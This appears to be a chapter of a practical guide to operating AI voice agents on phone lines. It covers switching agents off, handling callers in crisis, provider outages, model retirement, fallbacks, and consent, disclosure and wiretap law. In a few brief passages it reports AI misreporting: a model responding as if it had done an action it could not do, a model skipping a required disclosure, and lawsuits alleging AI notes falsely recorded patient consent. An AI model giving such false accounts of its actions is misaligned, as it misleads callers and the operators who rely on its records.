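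Switching the agent off overwhelms the 16 employees almost at once. They can finish two calls a minute while ten arrive, so after ten minutes 80 callers are waiting and the last of them faces a 40-minute wait. The routine calls that the agent used to finish may be shorter, but even if they take four minutes instead of eight, the line needs 46 people rather than 80, still almost three times the number on duty. An operator needs a plan for the callers it can't answer, such as taking urgent calls first and offering the others a callback.

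### Stopping one call, one function or the whole service

| What stops | Who may stop it | What callers hear | Work under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | Any employee watching it, or an automatic check | "I'm passing you to a colleague" | The server blocks new actions and shows the employee what is unfinished |
| One function, such as refunds | The shift supervisor | "I can't give refunds at the moment, but a colleague can ring you back" | The server refuses new refunds and checks those already sent |
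| The whole service | A named person on duty at all hours | A recorded message, then a queue for staff | The server blocks all changes and lists unfinished ones for staff |

To stop the agent on a single call without disconnecting the caller, the server can end only the agent's connection if the call is a conference. With direct SIP, it has to transfer the caller. The hang-up command is the wrong method because it disconnects the caller too. Telling the model to be quiet isn't enough either, because, as OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* explains, instructions don't precisely control when the model stops speaking.

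To stop a function, the operator should first block it on its own server, which takes effect on every call at once. It can then remove the tool, along with any mention of it in the agent's instructions. OpenAI warns that a model may respond as if it had completed an action if its instructions mention a tool it doesn't have. In the Realtime API, the operator can change the tools and the instructions during a call.

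When the whole service stops, the carrier should send new calls straight to staff. If the operator's server only rejects them, the callers reach nobody. The operator also has to deal with the calls in progress, about 40 if the agent's calls last four minutes on average. If the fault affects only refunds, those calls can finish with refunds blocked. If the agent is giving dangerous advice, the server has to remove it from every call, even though most callers will then have to queue.

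Outbound calls take longer to stop. A phone that is already ringing can ring for up to three minutes, and OpenAI allows a connected outbound call to last up to two hours. The operator has to stop the dialling software first and then set a deadline for the remaining calls.

An employee who sees serious harm should be able to stop the agent without asking permission, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a delay. The agent can stay off until a second person confirms that the cause is gone. Staff who take over should check each unfinished action before repeating it, or the customer may receive two refunds.

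The switch should also work at the carrier, in case the operator's server or the model provider fails. In May 2026, a fault at OpenAI stopped new SIP calls from reaching many operators' agents, as users reported in *Realtime API SIP inbound calls failing again before webhook dispatch* (2026). Operators without another route had no way to answer those calls.

### Callers in crisis

If a caller says she wants to die, ending the call may harm her. She may take it as a rejection, and it's possible that nobody knows where she is. But any of the agent's hang-up tool, a time limit on silence, the provider's safety software or an employee's stop button can end the call.

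When the agent or a check detects a crisis, the server should disable the hang-up tool and the silence limit. A conference call keeps the caller connected even if the provider ends the agent's session. If that happens, the server can play the caller a recorded request to stay on the line while it rings an employee.

OpenAI lists self-harm as a reason to transfer a caller without further troubleshooting, but its sample wording for transfers is "Thanks for your patience—I'm connecting you with a specialist now." A suicidal caller should hear something better, such as "I'm getting a person for you now, and I'll stay on the line until they're here." The operator should ask people with crisis-line experience to write the wording for these calls. While the caller waits, the agent can ask where she is and whether it's safe to call her back on the same number.

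Her call should go to the front of the queue. With 16 employees on duty, as in the earlier example, one such caller in five would find everyone busy. She would then wait about 30 seconds on average at the front of the queue for someone to become free. If she instead joined the back of the queue ten minutes after a switch-off, she would wait 40 minutes behind 80 other callers. Amazon's call-centre product can also ring an employee who is on another call, and the employee can then put the current caller on hold (AWS's *Amazon Connect Customer launches the ability to interrupt an agent* (2026)).

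A blind transfer is a poor choice here because the caller may be left alone on the line while the phone rings. The agent should leave the call only after the employee has spoken to her, and the employee should stay on the line while connecting her to a crisis line or the emergency services. An emergency centre may receive the operator's registered address instead of the caller's, so the employee has to tell the centre where the caller is.

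A restaurant has no staff trained for such calls, but it can choose a crisis line in advance and show employees how to stay on the call. It also has to decide who will call back if the caller hangs up, and when to call the emergency services.

If the operator switches off the whole service during a call, the agent should normally stay with the caller until a person joins. But if the agent is saying harmful things, the server should silence it, play the recorded message and keep the line open.

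## Keeping the service working through outages and model changes

A call to a voice agent depends on several services, most of them run by other companies. If one fails, the operator may suddenly need several times as many staff as it has on duty.

| Service | Who usually runs it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Phone line and SIP trunk | The carrier | Callers can't get through |
| Voice model | The model provider | Calls don't connect, or callers hear silence |
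| Operator's server | The operator | New calls go unanswered, and the agent can't act |
| Booking system | The operator or a supplier | The agent talks normally but can't look anything up |

If each of these four services works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all four work at once 99.6% of the time (0.999⁴). The line is then down for 2.9 hours in a 30-day month, compared with 43 minutes for each service alone. Adding a background model that works 99% of the time would raise the downtime to about 10 hours.

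Failures are often related. The talking model and the observer in LiveKit's ride-sharing example were both among the models that returned errors or slowed down for half an hour on March 4, 2026. OpenAI (2026) explains that its software queued changes to computing capacity during a pause and then made them all at once, which took many machines out of service. When failures overlap, an operator can lose its agent and its safety check together, although the overlap doesn't increase the total time lost.

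### Outages at the provider

A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year. OpenAI's SIP service was down for 20 hours in a single outage in March 2026. In *Invalid SDP error on new call to SIP endpoint* (2026), a thread on its developer forum, OpenAI explained that after a network change, the software that notifies operators of incoming calls was still using an address that no longer existed. Operators' servers never received the notifications, and nearly all calls failed from about 4:15 pm Pacific time on March 23 until 12:15 pm the next day.

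OpenAI's alerts missed the problem because the failures produced SIP errors instead of ordinary web errors. A developer reported it on the forum within an hour, but the status page had no entry for another 17 hours. The entry described "elevated error rates", although users said every call was failing. It also listed the start time as about midnight, nearly eight hours too late. An operator that relied on the entry to decide whom to call back would have missed everyone who called that evening.

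New SIP calls failed again on May 13. One developer's last successful call was at 00:24 UTC, according to *Realtime API SIP inbound calls failing again before webhook dispatch*. OpenAI's status entry, *Realtime API* (2026), is titled "SIP/WebRTC flow are down" but labeled "degraded performance". The entry was opened at 6:28 am and closed at 9:23 am. If those times are in UTC, operators waited about six hours for OpenAI to confirm the problem.

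The developer quickly located the fault by calling a public echo service from the same phone account. That call connected, so the carrier was working. Another developer's team introduced a configuration error while trying to fix the outage, and its calls kept failing after OpenAI had restored the service. Operators should therefore locate a fault before changing anything, and keep a copy of the last working configuration.

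During the May outage, some calls still got through over a WebSocket, the kind of connection an audio bridge uses. A developer in *Invalid SDP error on new call to SIP endpoint* had recommended using a WebSocket in March, despite the poorer sound. An operator can therefore protect itself from some outages without changing provider.

A voice platform can also have a hidden dependency. Deepgram, a speech company, sells a voice agent service that can run on OpenAI's language models. When those models began returning errors in October 2025, Deepgram's *Downstream third-party provider outage (OpenAI LLMs)* (2025) advised customers to switch to another model or provider.

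### Failures that leave the line open

A call that connects but doesn't work is harder to detect than a dead line, because many of the operator's records look normal.

| Fault | What the caller hears | What the operator's records may show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's audio doesn't arrive | Silence | A normal transcript |
| The caller's audio doesn't arrive | "Are you still there?" | A caller who says nothing |
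| Replies get slower | Longer and longer pauses | Completed replies |
| The booking system fails | A fluent agent that can't finish anything | Tool errors, or only apologies |

Developers reported the first of these faults on OpenAI's SIP service in October 2025. In *[BUG] SIP Realtime API* (2025), one developer describes calls that worked on October 18, but by October 22 callers heard nothing, even though the logs contained the agent's greeting. A recording of the network traffic during one 50-second call contained no audio from OpenAI.

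These are user reports. According to replies that seem to come from OpenAI's engineers, OpenAI had begun waiting for the carrier's final acknowledgement before sending audio, so that callers wouldn't miss the first moments of speech. An error in the return address OpenAI supplied apparently kept some acknowledgements from arriving, so the audio on those calls never started.

A model can also stop understanding callers' speech. *Suddenly the Gemini Live API stopped understanding input audio* (2025) reports that two of Google's models stopped understanding users overnight, although the application hadn't changed.

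Delays can affect a whole service or grow within a single call. OpenAI's *Increased latency on realtime, chat completions and text embedding APIs* (2025) records nearly four hours of slow responses on August 21, 2025. In *Gemini Live Native latency increases over session (real-time translation)*, a developer reports that the delay grew from 0.3 seconds to as much as 1.4 seconds within a few minutes and returned to normal after a restart.

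It isn't always clear who caused a delay. In *Does anyone else see increase in timeouts from gpt-realtime* (2026), a developer reported that many more replies timed out in June, while OpenAI's status page showed no problem. But the developer had also updated the software that connects to the model at about the same time.

Operators can detect most of these faults with automatic test calls over the ordinary phone network. The test caller asks a question with a known answer, such as the opening hours, and has the agent look up a dummy booking. The test software should check the sound at the caller's end, because the agent's transcript looked normal during the silent calls. A 30-second test every five minutes costs about $7 a day in GPT-Live charges (288 calls × 0.5 minutes × $0.05 per minute), plus charges for the phone calls and the background model.

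Real calls can reveal a fault faster. On a line that receives ten calls a minute, an outage like the one in March would make ten calls in a row fail within about a minute.

### Limits on how many calls can run at once

Providers limit the number of simultaneous sessions. OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* lists limits from 25 to 500, depending on the customer's usage tier. AWS's *Nova 2 Sonic* lists a default, non-adjustable limit of 20 per account in each of four regions. Amazon doesn't move Nova 2 Sonic calls between regions automatically, so the operator has to spread them.

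The line in the earlier staffing example has about 40 calls in progress at any moment, each lasting four minutes on average. The Erlang B formula estimates how many callers will find every session in use, assuming calls arrive at random and nobody who fails to get through tries again.

| Sessions available | Example | Callers refused |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Nova 2 Sonic in one region | 52% |
| 25 | GPT-Live, tier 1 | 41% |
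| 40 | Nova 2 Sonic in two regions | 12% |
| 50 | GPT-Live, tier 2 | 2% |
| 60 | Nova 2 Sonic in three regions | Less than 0.1% |

The real figures may be worse, because refused callers do ring back, especially after an outage. Outbound calls and test calls also use up sessions. An operator needs enough sessions at its backup provider too, because a backup with 25 sessions would turn away four in ten callers when the main agent failed.

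### Long calls and lost details

Some providers also limit how long a connection can last. AWS says a Nova 2 Sonic connection lasts at most 8 minutes. Google's *Session management with Live API*, written for an earlier generation of its Live models, gives limits of about 10 minutes for a connection and 15 minutes for an audio session if the operator hasn't turned on compression of the conversation history.

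Even when calls average four minutes, some can exceed these limits. If call lengths follow an exponential distribution, a common assumption in call centre planning, about 14% of calls last more than 8 minutes and 8% last more than 10. These long calls probably include many of the hardest problems and the callers who need the most time.

The operator's software therefore has to open a new connection during the call and carry the conversation over. Google sends a warning with the time remaining, and its resumption token works for two hours after a session ends. Pipecat, a framework for building voice agents, automatically replaces Nova Sonic connections before the limit. The operator should test the switch while a caller is talking, and avoid switching while a tool is running.

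A call can also exceed the model's context window. Google's *Manage sessions for the Live API* warns that a session with more than 128,000 tokens may end abruptly or make the model hallucinate or slow down. AWS's model card, *Nova 2 Sonic*, lists a context window of a million tokens, so calls on that service should reach the connection limit first.

When its memory fills up, GPT-Live automatically starts the replacement voice engine described earlier. The new engine receives at most 8,192 tokens of the conversation, about 7% of what the old engine held, and some of those tokens may be a summary. Fewer words are lost than that percentage suggests, because much of the old memory is audio. As text, 8,192 tokens is roughly 6,000 English words, or 40 minutes of continuous speech.

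But a summary can leave out a detail that matters later. Suppose a caller to a travel company says early on that her son has a nut allergy, and an hour later the agent orders the family's meals. If the summary mentions only "dietary needs", the agent may order him a meal containing nuts. The operator's server should save the allergy when the caller confirms it, and check the meal order against that record.

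Instructions that the operator adds during a call need similar care. OpenAI promises to preserve the instructions from the start of the session, but makes no such promise for later ones. If a guardrail adds an instruction to stop offering refunds, the server should save that instruction, repeat it from time to time in a long call, and keep blocking the refunds.

### Models that change or disappear

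Even without an outage, a service can change when the provider updates or retires its model. For example, a cascade that uses OpenAI's TTS-1 for speech, GPT-4.1 for language and Whisper for transcription would lose all three within eight weeks, because OpenAI plans to shut down TTS-1 on January 6, 2027, GPT-4.1 on January 14 and Whisper on February 26.

The recommended replacement for a model may be worse for a particular operator. In *Realtime regression in non-English production voice agents*, a developer who runs Romanian phone agents compares an October 2025 version of OpenAI's small Realtime model with its successor. The newer version told a patient that a clinic had a neurology department when it didn't. A larger model would have cost about three times as much, too much for the developer's low-priced service.

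Another developer, in *Gpt-realtime now shows "Deprecated"*, found that the original GPT-Realtime successfully turned voice commands into tool calls 98–100% of the time. The rate fell to about 75% with version 1.5 and to at most 20% with version 2. The Romanian developer had spent thousands of hours on testing and prototypes. An agent tuned for one model tends to do worse on another, so any operator that has tuned its agent carefully may face the same problem.

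A fixed model version would give operators more control over when model changes affect them, but some providers don't offer one, and those that do retire them in different ways.

| Service | Fixed version | Notice before retirement | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Realtime | Dated versions | At least six months for generally available models | Fail |
| GPT-Live-1 | No dated version listed | The same policy | Fail |
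| Google's Gemini API | Named versions | Two weeks in one recent case | Often go to a newer model |
| Google Cloud | Named versions with an end date | The end date is public | Usually fail |
| Amazon Nova 2 Sonic | A numbered version | At least 12 months of service after launch | Fail |

OpenAI's minimum notice before retiring a model is three months for specialised variants, and preview models may get only two weeks. It can also give less notice for safety or legal reasons. It announced the end of GPT-4.1 only three months ahead.

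Amazon gives either six months' or 45 days' notice before retiring its newer models, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*. Nova 2 Sonic is older and falls under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which guarantees at least 12 months on the service. It launched on December 2, 2025, so that guarantee has expired, although Amazon has set no end date. The first Nova Sonic lasted about 18 months.

A model can change while its version number stays the same, as Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic did in May 2026. Such an update is convenient because it requires no work from operators, but they may not notice that their agents now behave differently.

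Google often redirects requests for an older model to a newer one instead of refusing them. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and announced on October 8 that requests for it were going to version 3.8. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's notices, records that on December 1 Google gave two weeks' notice that it would redirect requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon. These are text models, so the change would affect a cascade or an agent that delegates work to them. Calls would still connect, but some replies might be slower because Carbon can take longer over complex tasks.

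On Google Cloud, a request for a retired model typically returns an error, according to Google. *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* lists December 13, 2026 as the retirement date for one of Google's voice models. If an operator is still using that model on that day, its phone line could stop working, though the failure would be easy to notice.

New voice models can also sound different or take turns differently. Google released Gemini 4 Live on December 2 with new turn detection for phone calls, so an operator that chose its pause settings for Gemini 3.8 Live would have to retest them with slow speakers.

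Operators should record the exact name of every model used in each call, so they can connect a change in results with a change of model. When they receive notice that a model will be retired, they should start testing a replacement and send it a small share of calls first, while they can still go back to the old model.

### What to use when the agent fails

The operator should arrange its fallbacks in advance, starting with the one that disrupts the call least.

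| Fallback | Trigger | Cost | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconnect with saved state | The agent's session ends but the caller is still there | A few seconds' wait | The agent repeats a question or an action |
| 2. Second provider | Two failed reconnections, or three failed test calls | A second agent to build and maintain | Different mistakes |
| 3. Keypad menu | Both agents fail | A simple menu at the carrier | Outdated options, or none that fits |
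| 4. People | The menu can't help | Staff time | A long queue |
| 5. Callback | The expected wait passes ten minutes | Staff time later | Nobody rings, or the wrong person answers |

Callers who may be in danger should skip the first three steps and go straight to a person. The menu should offer that choice first.

Reconnecting works only if the caller is still on the line. In a conference call or an audio bridge, the operator can play "One moment, please" while its server opens a new session. With direct SIP, the caller may be cut off and have to call again. The server can give a new GPT-Live session up to 128 earlier messages, totaling at most 8,192 tokens. The server should also add its own record of confirmed details and check unfinished actions before the agent tries them again.

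OpenAI also lets an operator continue from a saved recording of an earlier session, which it calls forking. The recording must be complete, so forking suits a caller who rings back later better than a call that has just broken off. OpenAI keeps completed recordings for 30 days. The agent should repeat the identity check before continuing.

**A second provider** protects only part of the chain. In the earlier calculation, two independent voice providers that each work 99.9% of the time would both be down for less than three seconds a month. If the switch between them fails one time in 20, that downtime rises to about two minutes. The other three services are still down for 2.2 hours, so adding a second voice provider cuts the total of 2.9 hours by about 43 minutes at most.

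That average understates how much a backup helps during a long outage. After March, one developer set up OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud as a fallback. This helps when OpenAI's own connection service fails, but Azure and OpenAI's service may not be fully independent. When calls went silent in October 2025, developers traced OpenAI's audio servers to Azure addresses.

The backup may also be much worse at the job, as the wide gap between models in DuplexWorld suggests. An operator could let a weaker backup answer questions about opening hours and leave account changes to people. It should also send the backup some calls every week, because once Amazon schedules one of its newer models for retirement, a customer that hasn't used the model for 15 days may lose access.

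A keypad menu should run at the carrier so that it still works if the operator's server is down. It can play the opening hours, record cancellations by booking number for staff to process later, and connect urgent callers to a person. Someone has to update it whenever the hours or phone numbers change, even though callers rarely hear it.

**People** can handle requests that the menu can't, but the queue grows quickly. In the earlier staffing example, a one-hour outage creates five hours of work for all 16 employees, even if no new calls arrive.

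**Callbacks** spread that work over a longer period, but they don't reduce it. The operator should promise a callback time it can meet and store the list of callers somewhere that doesn't depend on the failed service. Callers can't easily tell a real callback from a fraudster's, so the employee should give the reference number the caller received when requesting the callback, and shouldn't ask for passwords or codes.

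If only the booking system fails, the operator may not need any of these. It can switch off bookings alone and have the agent take messages from callers who want to book, while other callers continue as usual.

When the main service recovers, the operator should wait for several successful test calls, then send it only a small share of new callers at first. Calls already in progress can finish on the backup service, because moving them would interrupt them again and risk losing details.

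## Telling callers, recording calls and meeting legal duties

Under US law, an operator needs people's permission to have its voice agent call them back after an outage, although it needed none to answer their incoming calls. Other legal duties arise later in the call.

| Stage | Main rule | Who bears it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing the call | US robocall law: consent before a call with an artificial voice | Whoever places the call | In force |
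| Saying that the voice is artificial | EU AI Act, Article 50 | The company that puts the agent into service under its own name | In force since August 2 |
| | US disclosure rule for AI-generated calls | Whoever places the call | Proposed in 2024 |
| Recording and listening | California Penal Code, sections 631 and 632 | The operator and its suppliers | In force, but courts disagree about suppliers |
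| Keeping the audio | EU data protection law: no longer than necessary | Mainly the operator | In force |
| Reaching a person | Spain's customer service act | Large companies and basic services | Companies must comply by late December |
| | US right to transfer from a foreign call centre | Communications companies | Proposed in March |

### Permission to place a call

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), the main US law on robocalls, restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, ruled in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* that this phrase covers AI-generated voices.

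The ruling put such calls under the same restrictions as older robocalls, as *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) explains. Some headlines wrongly reported that it had made them illegal. A business needs the person's consent before it calls, except in an emergency or under a specific exemption. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), telemarketing calls need written consent, even when an employee is on the line to control the voice. People can sue for $500 per unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

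A dental clinic's AI agent can answer any patient who calls, but the clinic needs a patient's consent before the agent calls them about an appointment. When a caller asks for a callback, the operator should record the request, the phone number and the caller's agreement that an AI agent may make the call.

The law has become less predictable since June 2025, when the Supreme Court held in McLaughlin v. McKesson that district courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the TCPA. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) reports that two district courts soon disagreed about text messages in decisions issued on the same day. A court could also reject the FCC's 2024 ruling, but this seems unlikely because a synthetic voice fits the ordinary meaning of "artificial voice".

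In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in Howard v. Republican National Committee that the relevant parts of the law cover only how a call begins. Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2026) explains that the case concerned a text message with a video that the recipient had to press to play. It would be risky for an operator to rely on this ruling to argue that the law doesn't cover a call that an employee opens and then hands to an AI agent, because the case didn't involve a live conversation.

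FCC rules have also let people withdraw their consent in any reasonable way, which could include telling the agent "stop calling me". The agent therefore needs a tool that records the refusal, and the dialling software has to check that record before each call. *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order for the FCC's September 30 meeting, would let businesses designate a single method for opting out and apply a refusal to one category of informational call. A patient who stopped payment reminders, for example, could still get appointment reminders. The FCC had already postponed until January 31, 2027 a stricter rule under which one refusal stops all robocalls from a business. Whatever the outcome, an operator that honours every spoken refusal won't have to argue about whether the person used the proper method.

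### Saying that the voice is artificial

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, people must be told by the start of the interaction that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A voice agent that says "mm-hmm" and replies promptly can pass for a human, so an operator shouldn't rely on that exception.

The duty falls on the system's "provider", which in the Act means the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. If a hotel buys a finished agent, the supplier has to build in the notice. A hotel that builds its own agent on GPT-Live is probably the provider itself, even though OpenAI hosts the model. For a large company, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

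In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying several parts of the Act, but not this duty. The only extension it proposed under Article 50 would give providers of systems already on the market more time to mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it. Article 50 also requires operators to tell callers if software infers emotions from their voices.

The US has no general federal equivalent. The FCC (2024) proposed defining AI-generated calls, requiring callers to disclose them, and making sure people who consent to such calls know that AI will make them. It took comments until October 2024 but doesn't appear to have adopted the rules.

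Some states have their own disclosure laws. Maine requires businesses to notify consumers when a chatbot, including one that speaks, could mislead them into thinking it is human. Utah requires a business to disclose its use of AI when a customer clearly asks, and licensed professionals such as doctors must disclose it at the start of high-risk conversations. California's 2019 law on bots covers only online communication.

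Providers can also require disclosure by contract. In guidance for its speech models, OpenAI has told operators to make clear to listeners that the voice is AI-generated. Since the rules differ by place and supplier, the simplest approach is for operators to say this at the start of every call.

### Consent to recording

Under US federal law, one party's consent is enough to record a call, so a business can generally record its own calls without asking. California and about a dozen other states require everyone's consent in at least some circumstances. A business often can't tell where a mobile caller is, so it should give everyone the same recording notice.

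Section 632 of California's penal code forbids recording a confidential conversation without the consent of all parties. It doesn't protect a conversation if the parties can reasonably expect someone to overhear or record it, so a clear notice at the start does much to make the operator's own recording lawful. A caller who objects needs an alternative, such as an employee on an unrecorded line, because a voice agent can't work without processing her voice.

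Section 631 is harder to satisfy because it forbids outsiders to listen in on a call without everyone's consent. The business is a party to the call, so its own listening doesn't count as eavesdropping. But the caller's voice also goes to the company that runs the AI, and courts disagree about whether that company is an outsider.

### When an AI company counts as an eavesdropper

The dispute grew out of two older California cases. In 1975 a court held that a man who taped his own phone call had not broken section 631. In 1985 the state's supreme court held that a man could sue someone who, at his former wife's request, had secretly listened to her call with him. An AI service resembles the tape recorder because one of the parties uses it, but it also resembles the secret listener because it belongs to someone outside the call.

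Courts have developed two main tests:

- **The extension test** treats the AI company as part of the business that uses it, unless the AI company uses the calls for its own purposes.
- **The capability test** treats the AI company as an outsider if it is able to use the calls for its own purposes, even if it never does.

Supporters of the extension test argue that renting software shouldn't be illegal if a business could lawfully do the same work with its own machine. Supporters of the capability test point out that section 631 has a separate clause against using information from an illegal interception. If listening broke the law only when the listener also used what it heard, that clause would add almost nothing. The 1985 court also didn't ask what the secret listener had done with the information.

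Misael Ambriz sued Google over a call to Verizon, a phone company that used Google's Cloud Contact Center AI. In June 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claim in *Ambriz v. Google* but allowed Ambriz to amend it. On February 10, 2025 the court applied the capability test to the amended claim and let it proceed, as Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) explains. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the court rejected all four of Google's defences to the section 631 claim.

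The next case involved an AI agent that spoke with callers itself. Eliza Taylor called a Domino's in Delano, California, and gave her name, address and card details to an agent run by ConverseNow. According to her complaint, such agents introduce themselves by name as employees of the store. ConverseNow said on its website that millions of conversations a month helped its "self-learning system" to improve.

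In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies* (August 2025), the same district court let Taylor's claims proceed under both sections. ConverseNow argued that it was a party to customers' calls because they went to its servers. The judge answered that, according to the complaint, customers thought they were talking to Domino's. ConverseNow also argued that nobody has a privacy interest in "pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms", but the judge pointed to the personal and card details that Taylor had given.

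Neither ruling found that a company broke the law. At this stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim.

Later rulings have differed. In November 2025 another California court let a claim proceed against Invoca, whose software analyses recorded customer calls. In January 2026 an Illinois court dismissed a claim against RingCentral, a phone company that used AI to transcribe calls to dental clinics. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, explain that the plaintiff relied only on federal law, which exempts communications providers for interceptions in the ordinary course of their business. They expect plaintiffs to favour places where they can also sue under state law.

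AI companies have another defence in federal court, where plaintiffs have to show a concrete injury. In Popa v. Microsoft (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that routine tracking on a website did not cause such an injury. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* argues that the ruling threatens the capability test, since a company's ability to misuse data may harm nobody. In July 2026 a court relied on Popa when it refused to allow a class action against an advertising company, because each person would have to prove an injury separately (Mayer Brown's *California District Court Relies on Popa v. Microsoft to Deny Class Certification* (2026)).

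So far, the predicted collapse hasn't happened. In August 2026 a federal judge allowed the main wiretapping claims against Otter.ai, which transcribes meetings, to proceed. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that she found a plausible injury in the recording, transcription and retention of private conversations without consent. Dinzeo (2026), in *AI changes the conversation around California’s wiretap law*, writes that the ruling could allow Otter.ai to be treated as an eavesdropper. Recorded conversations can reveal far more than website clicks, so voice companies should not rely on Popa. The federal injury requirement also doesn't bind California's state courts.

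California's legislature considered ending many of these lawsuits through Senate Bill 690, which originally would have exempted anything done for a "commercial business purpose" from sections 631 and 632. An analysis by the California Assembly, *SB 690* (2026), called that exemption too blunt because it could protect genuine privacy violations. According to Fenwick's *California Legislature Passes SB 690*, the version that passed on August 28, 2026 limits only lawsuits over "pen registers", devices that log whom someone contacts, and leaves enforcement against private businesses to the state's attorney general.

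Goodwin's *California Curbs CIPA “Pen Register” Suits* (2026) confirms that the final version of SB 690 leaves sections 631 and 632 unchanged. GovBuddy's *SB 690*, a page on a bill-tracking site, lists the bill as signed but still describes the original exemption, so an operator relying on it might wrongly think it no longer needed consent.

This dispute matters to operators even when the plaintiff sues only the AI company, because Section 631 also covers anyone who "aids, agrees with, employs, or conspires with" an eavesdropper. That could include the restaurant that hired the AI company. Damages can reach $5,000 per violation. The operator can reduce the risk by choosing a supplier that doesn't use calls for its own purposes and by telling callers that another company processes the call. A contractual ban on such use helps under the extension test, but a court that applies the capability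 test may still consider what the AI company could do with the calls.

### Making sure the caller hears the notice

OpenAI's guide to GPT-Live gives "This call may be recorded for quality and training purposes" as a sample disclosure. The sample doesn't mention that callers are talking to an AI agent or that another company receives the audio. Farley and Saladrigas warn that such standard wording may not be enough when an outside company analyses the call live.

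A notice for an outbound call in the US could be:

"This is Hartley Dental's AI assistant. We are recording this call, and an outside company's software processes it. Press 9 to stop these calls or 0 for a person."

At 2.5 words a second, this takes about 11 seconds to say. If the patient says "Who's this?" after three seconds and the agent stops to answer, she knows that she is talking to an AI agent but not that the clinic is recording her.

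A voice model does not reliably deliver the notice, even when nobody interrupts, because it may reword the notice or stay silent. For GPT-Live, OpenAI lets operators send an instruction to read a disclosure exactly and in full, and recommends this over its command for spoken updates, which allows paraphrasing. The model may still not comply. If it failed to give the full notice on 1% of 10,000 California calls, and each of those 100 callers had a valid claim for $5,000, the claims would total $500,000.

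When the exact wording matters, OpenAI recommends playing a recorded clip and controlling the agent's speech while the clip plays. On an inbound call, the carrier can play the clip before it connects the caller to the model. This also works with direct SIP, and the model provider receives no audio until the clip ends. On an outbound call, the operator can have its carrier dial the number and play the clip first, or use an audio bridge.

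Although the software stops the agent's own speech when the caller talks, it should let the clip finish. If the caller talks over an important part, the software can play the clip again. The operator also needs a version in every language the agent supports, which would mean 36 on a line like the Phoenix police's. Someone who joins the call later on speakerphone will have missed the notice, so the agent should repeat it if it detects a new voice.

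The server should mark the notice as delivered only when the clip has finished playing. A model's own notes are poor evidence that the notice was played. Farley and Saladrigas describe two California lawsuits over AI tools that record medical appointments. The plaintiffs allege that the tools' notes falsely stated that patients had been told about the recording and had agreed to it.

### Keeping or deleting the audio

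A recording may contain a caller's address, card number and medical history, so deleting it soon is the safest way to protect the caller's privacy. EU data protection law prohibits companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. But without the recording, an operator may be unable to find out whether the agent misled the caller, and reviewers can't learn from the call.

OpenAI can store GPT-Live recordings for 30 days, but this is off by default. An operator can turn storage on for its project and then for each session. The operator can download each recording as a stereo file with the caller on the left channel and the agent on the right, which helps a reviewer when both spoke at once.

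OpenAI also offers some customers zero data retention, which keeps this storage off even if the operator requests storage. An operator that chooses it for privacy loses the provider's recording and can't continue a saved session. It can still record calls through its carrier or an audio bridge, but it has to protect those files itself.

Even a stored GPT-Live recording doesn't prove that the caller heard the notice. If the carrier played the notice before the session began, the recording doesn't include it.

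The 30-day limit is also short compared with the time people have to sue, generally four years under the TCPA and one year under California's wiretapping law. The operator can reduce the conflict between privacy and evidence by keeping small records for much longer than the audio. This is one possible arrangement:

| Record | What it helps to settle | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to outbound calls, and any refusal | Whether the operator could place the call | At least four years after the last call |
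| Version of the notice, and when it finished playing | Whether the operator gave notice | Four years |
| Confirmed details and completed actions | What the agent changed | As long as the customer can dispute it |
| Audio | What each person said | A few weeks, or until any dispute ends |

Deleting the audio quickly doesn't help if the provider has already used it for something else. In a 2024 case that the Taylor ruling describes, a Capital One customer sued Amazon over Amazon Connect. The customer quoted service terms that let Amazon use calls to develop and improve its AI technologies, and the court let the claim proceed. Google's terms for the Gemini API have allowed Google to improve its products with content from free accounts, but not from paid ones. An operator should therefore never use a free test account for real calls.

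A supplier's terms may also affect what an operator tells callers. ConverseNow's terms barred restaurants from implying that ConverseNow provided, sponsored or endorsed their customer data. The terms don't clearly forbid mentioning ConverseNow, but an operator should have its supplier approve the wording of the notice to callers before launch.

### The right to reach a person

Callers in the US have no general federal right to speak to a human. The nearest FCC proposal, *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (2026), would let customers of phone, internet and TV companies who reach a foreign call centre ask for a transfer to a representative in the US. According to Cooley's *FCC Proposes Sweeping Rules on Foreign Call Centers* (2026), employees abroad would have to tell callers about this right when each call begins, and transferred callers could not wait longer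 than callers who reached a US centre first. The proposal isn't aimed at AI agents, so it probably wouldn't help someone stuck with one. A 2025 Senate bill, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would require businesses to disclose the use of AI and transfer callers to a person in the US on request.

The EU has no general right either, but its data protection law lets people ask for human intervention when a company makes certain important decisions about them, such as refusing a loan, by automated means alone. Since June 2026, EU rules on financial services sold at a distance have also given consumers a right to human help when a company uses online tools such as chatbots. It is less clear whether this right covers a voice agent on an ordinary phone line.

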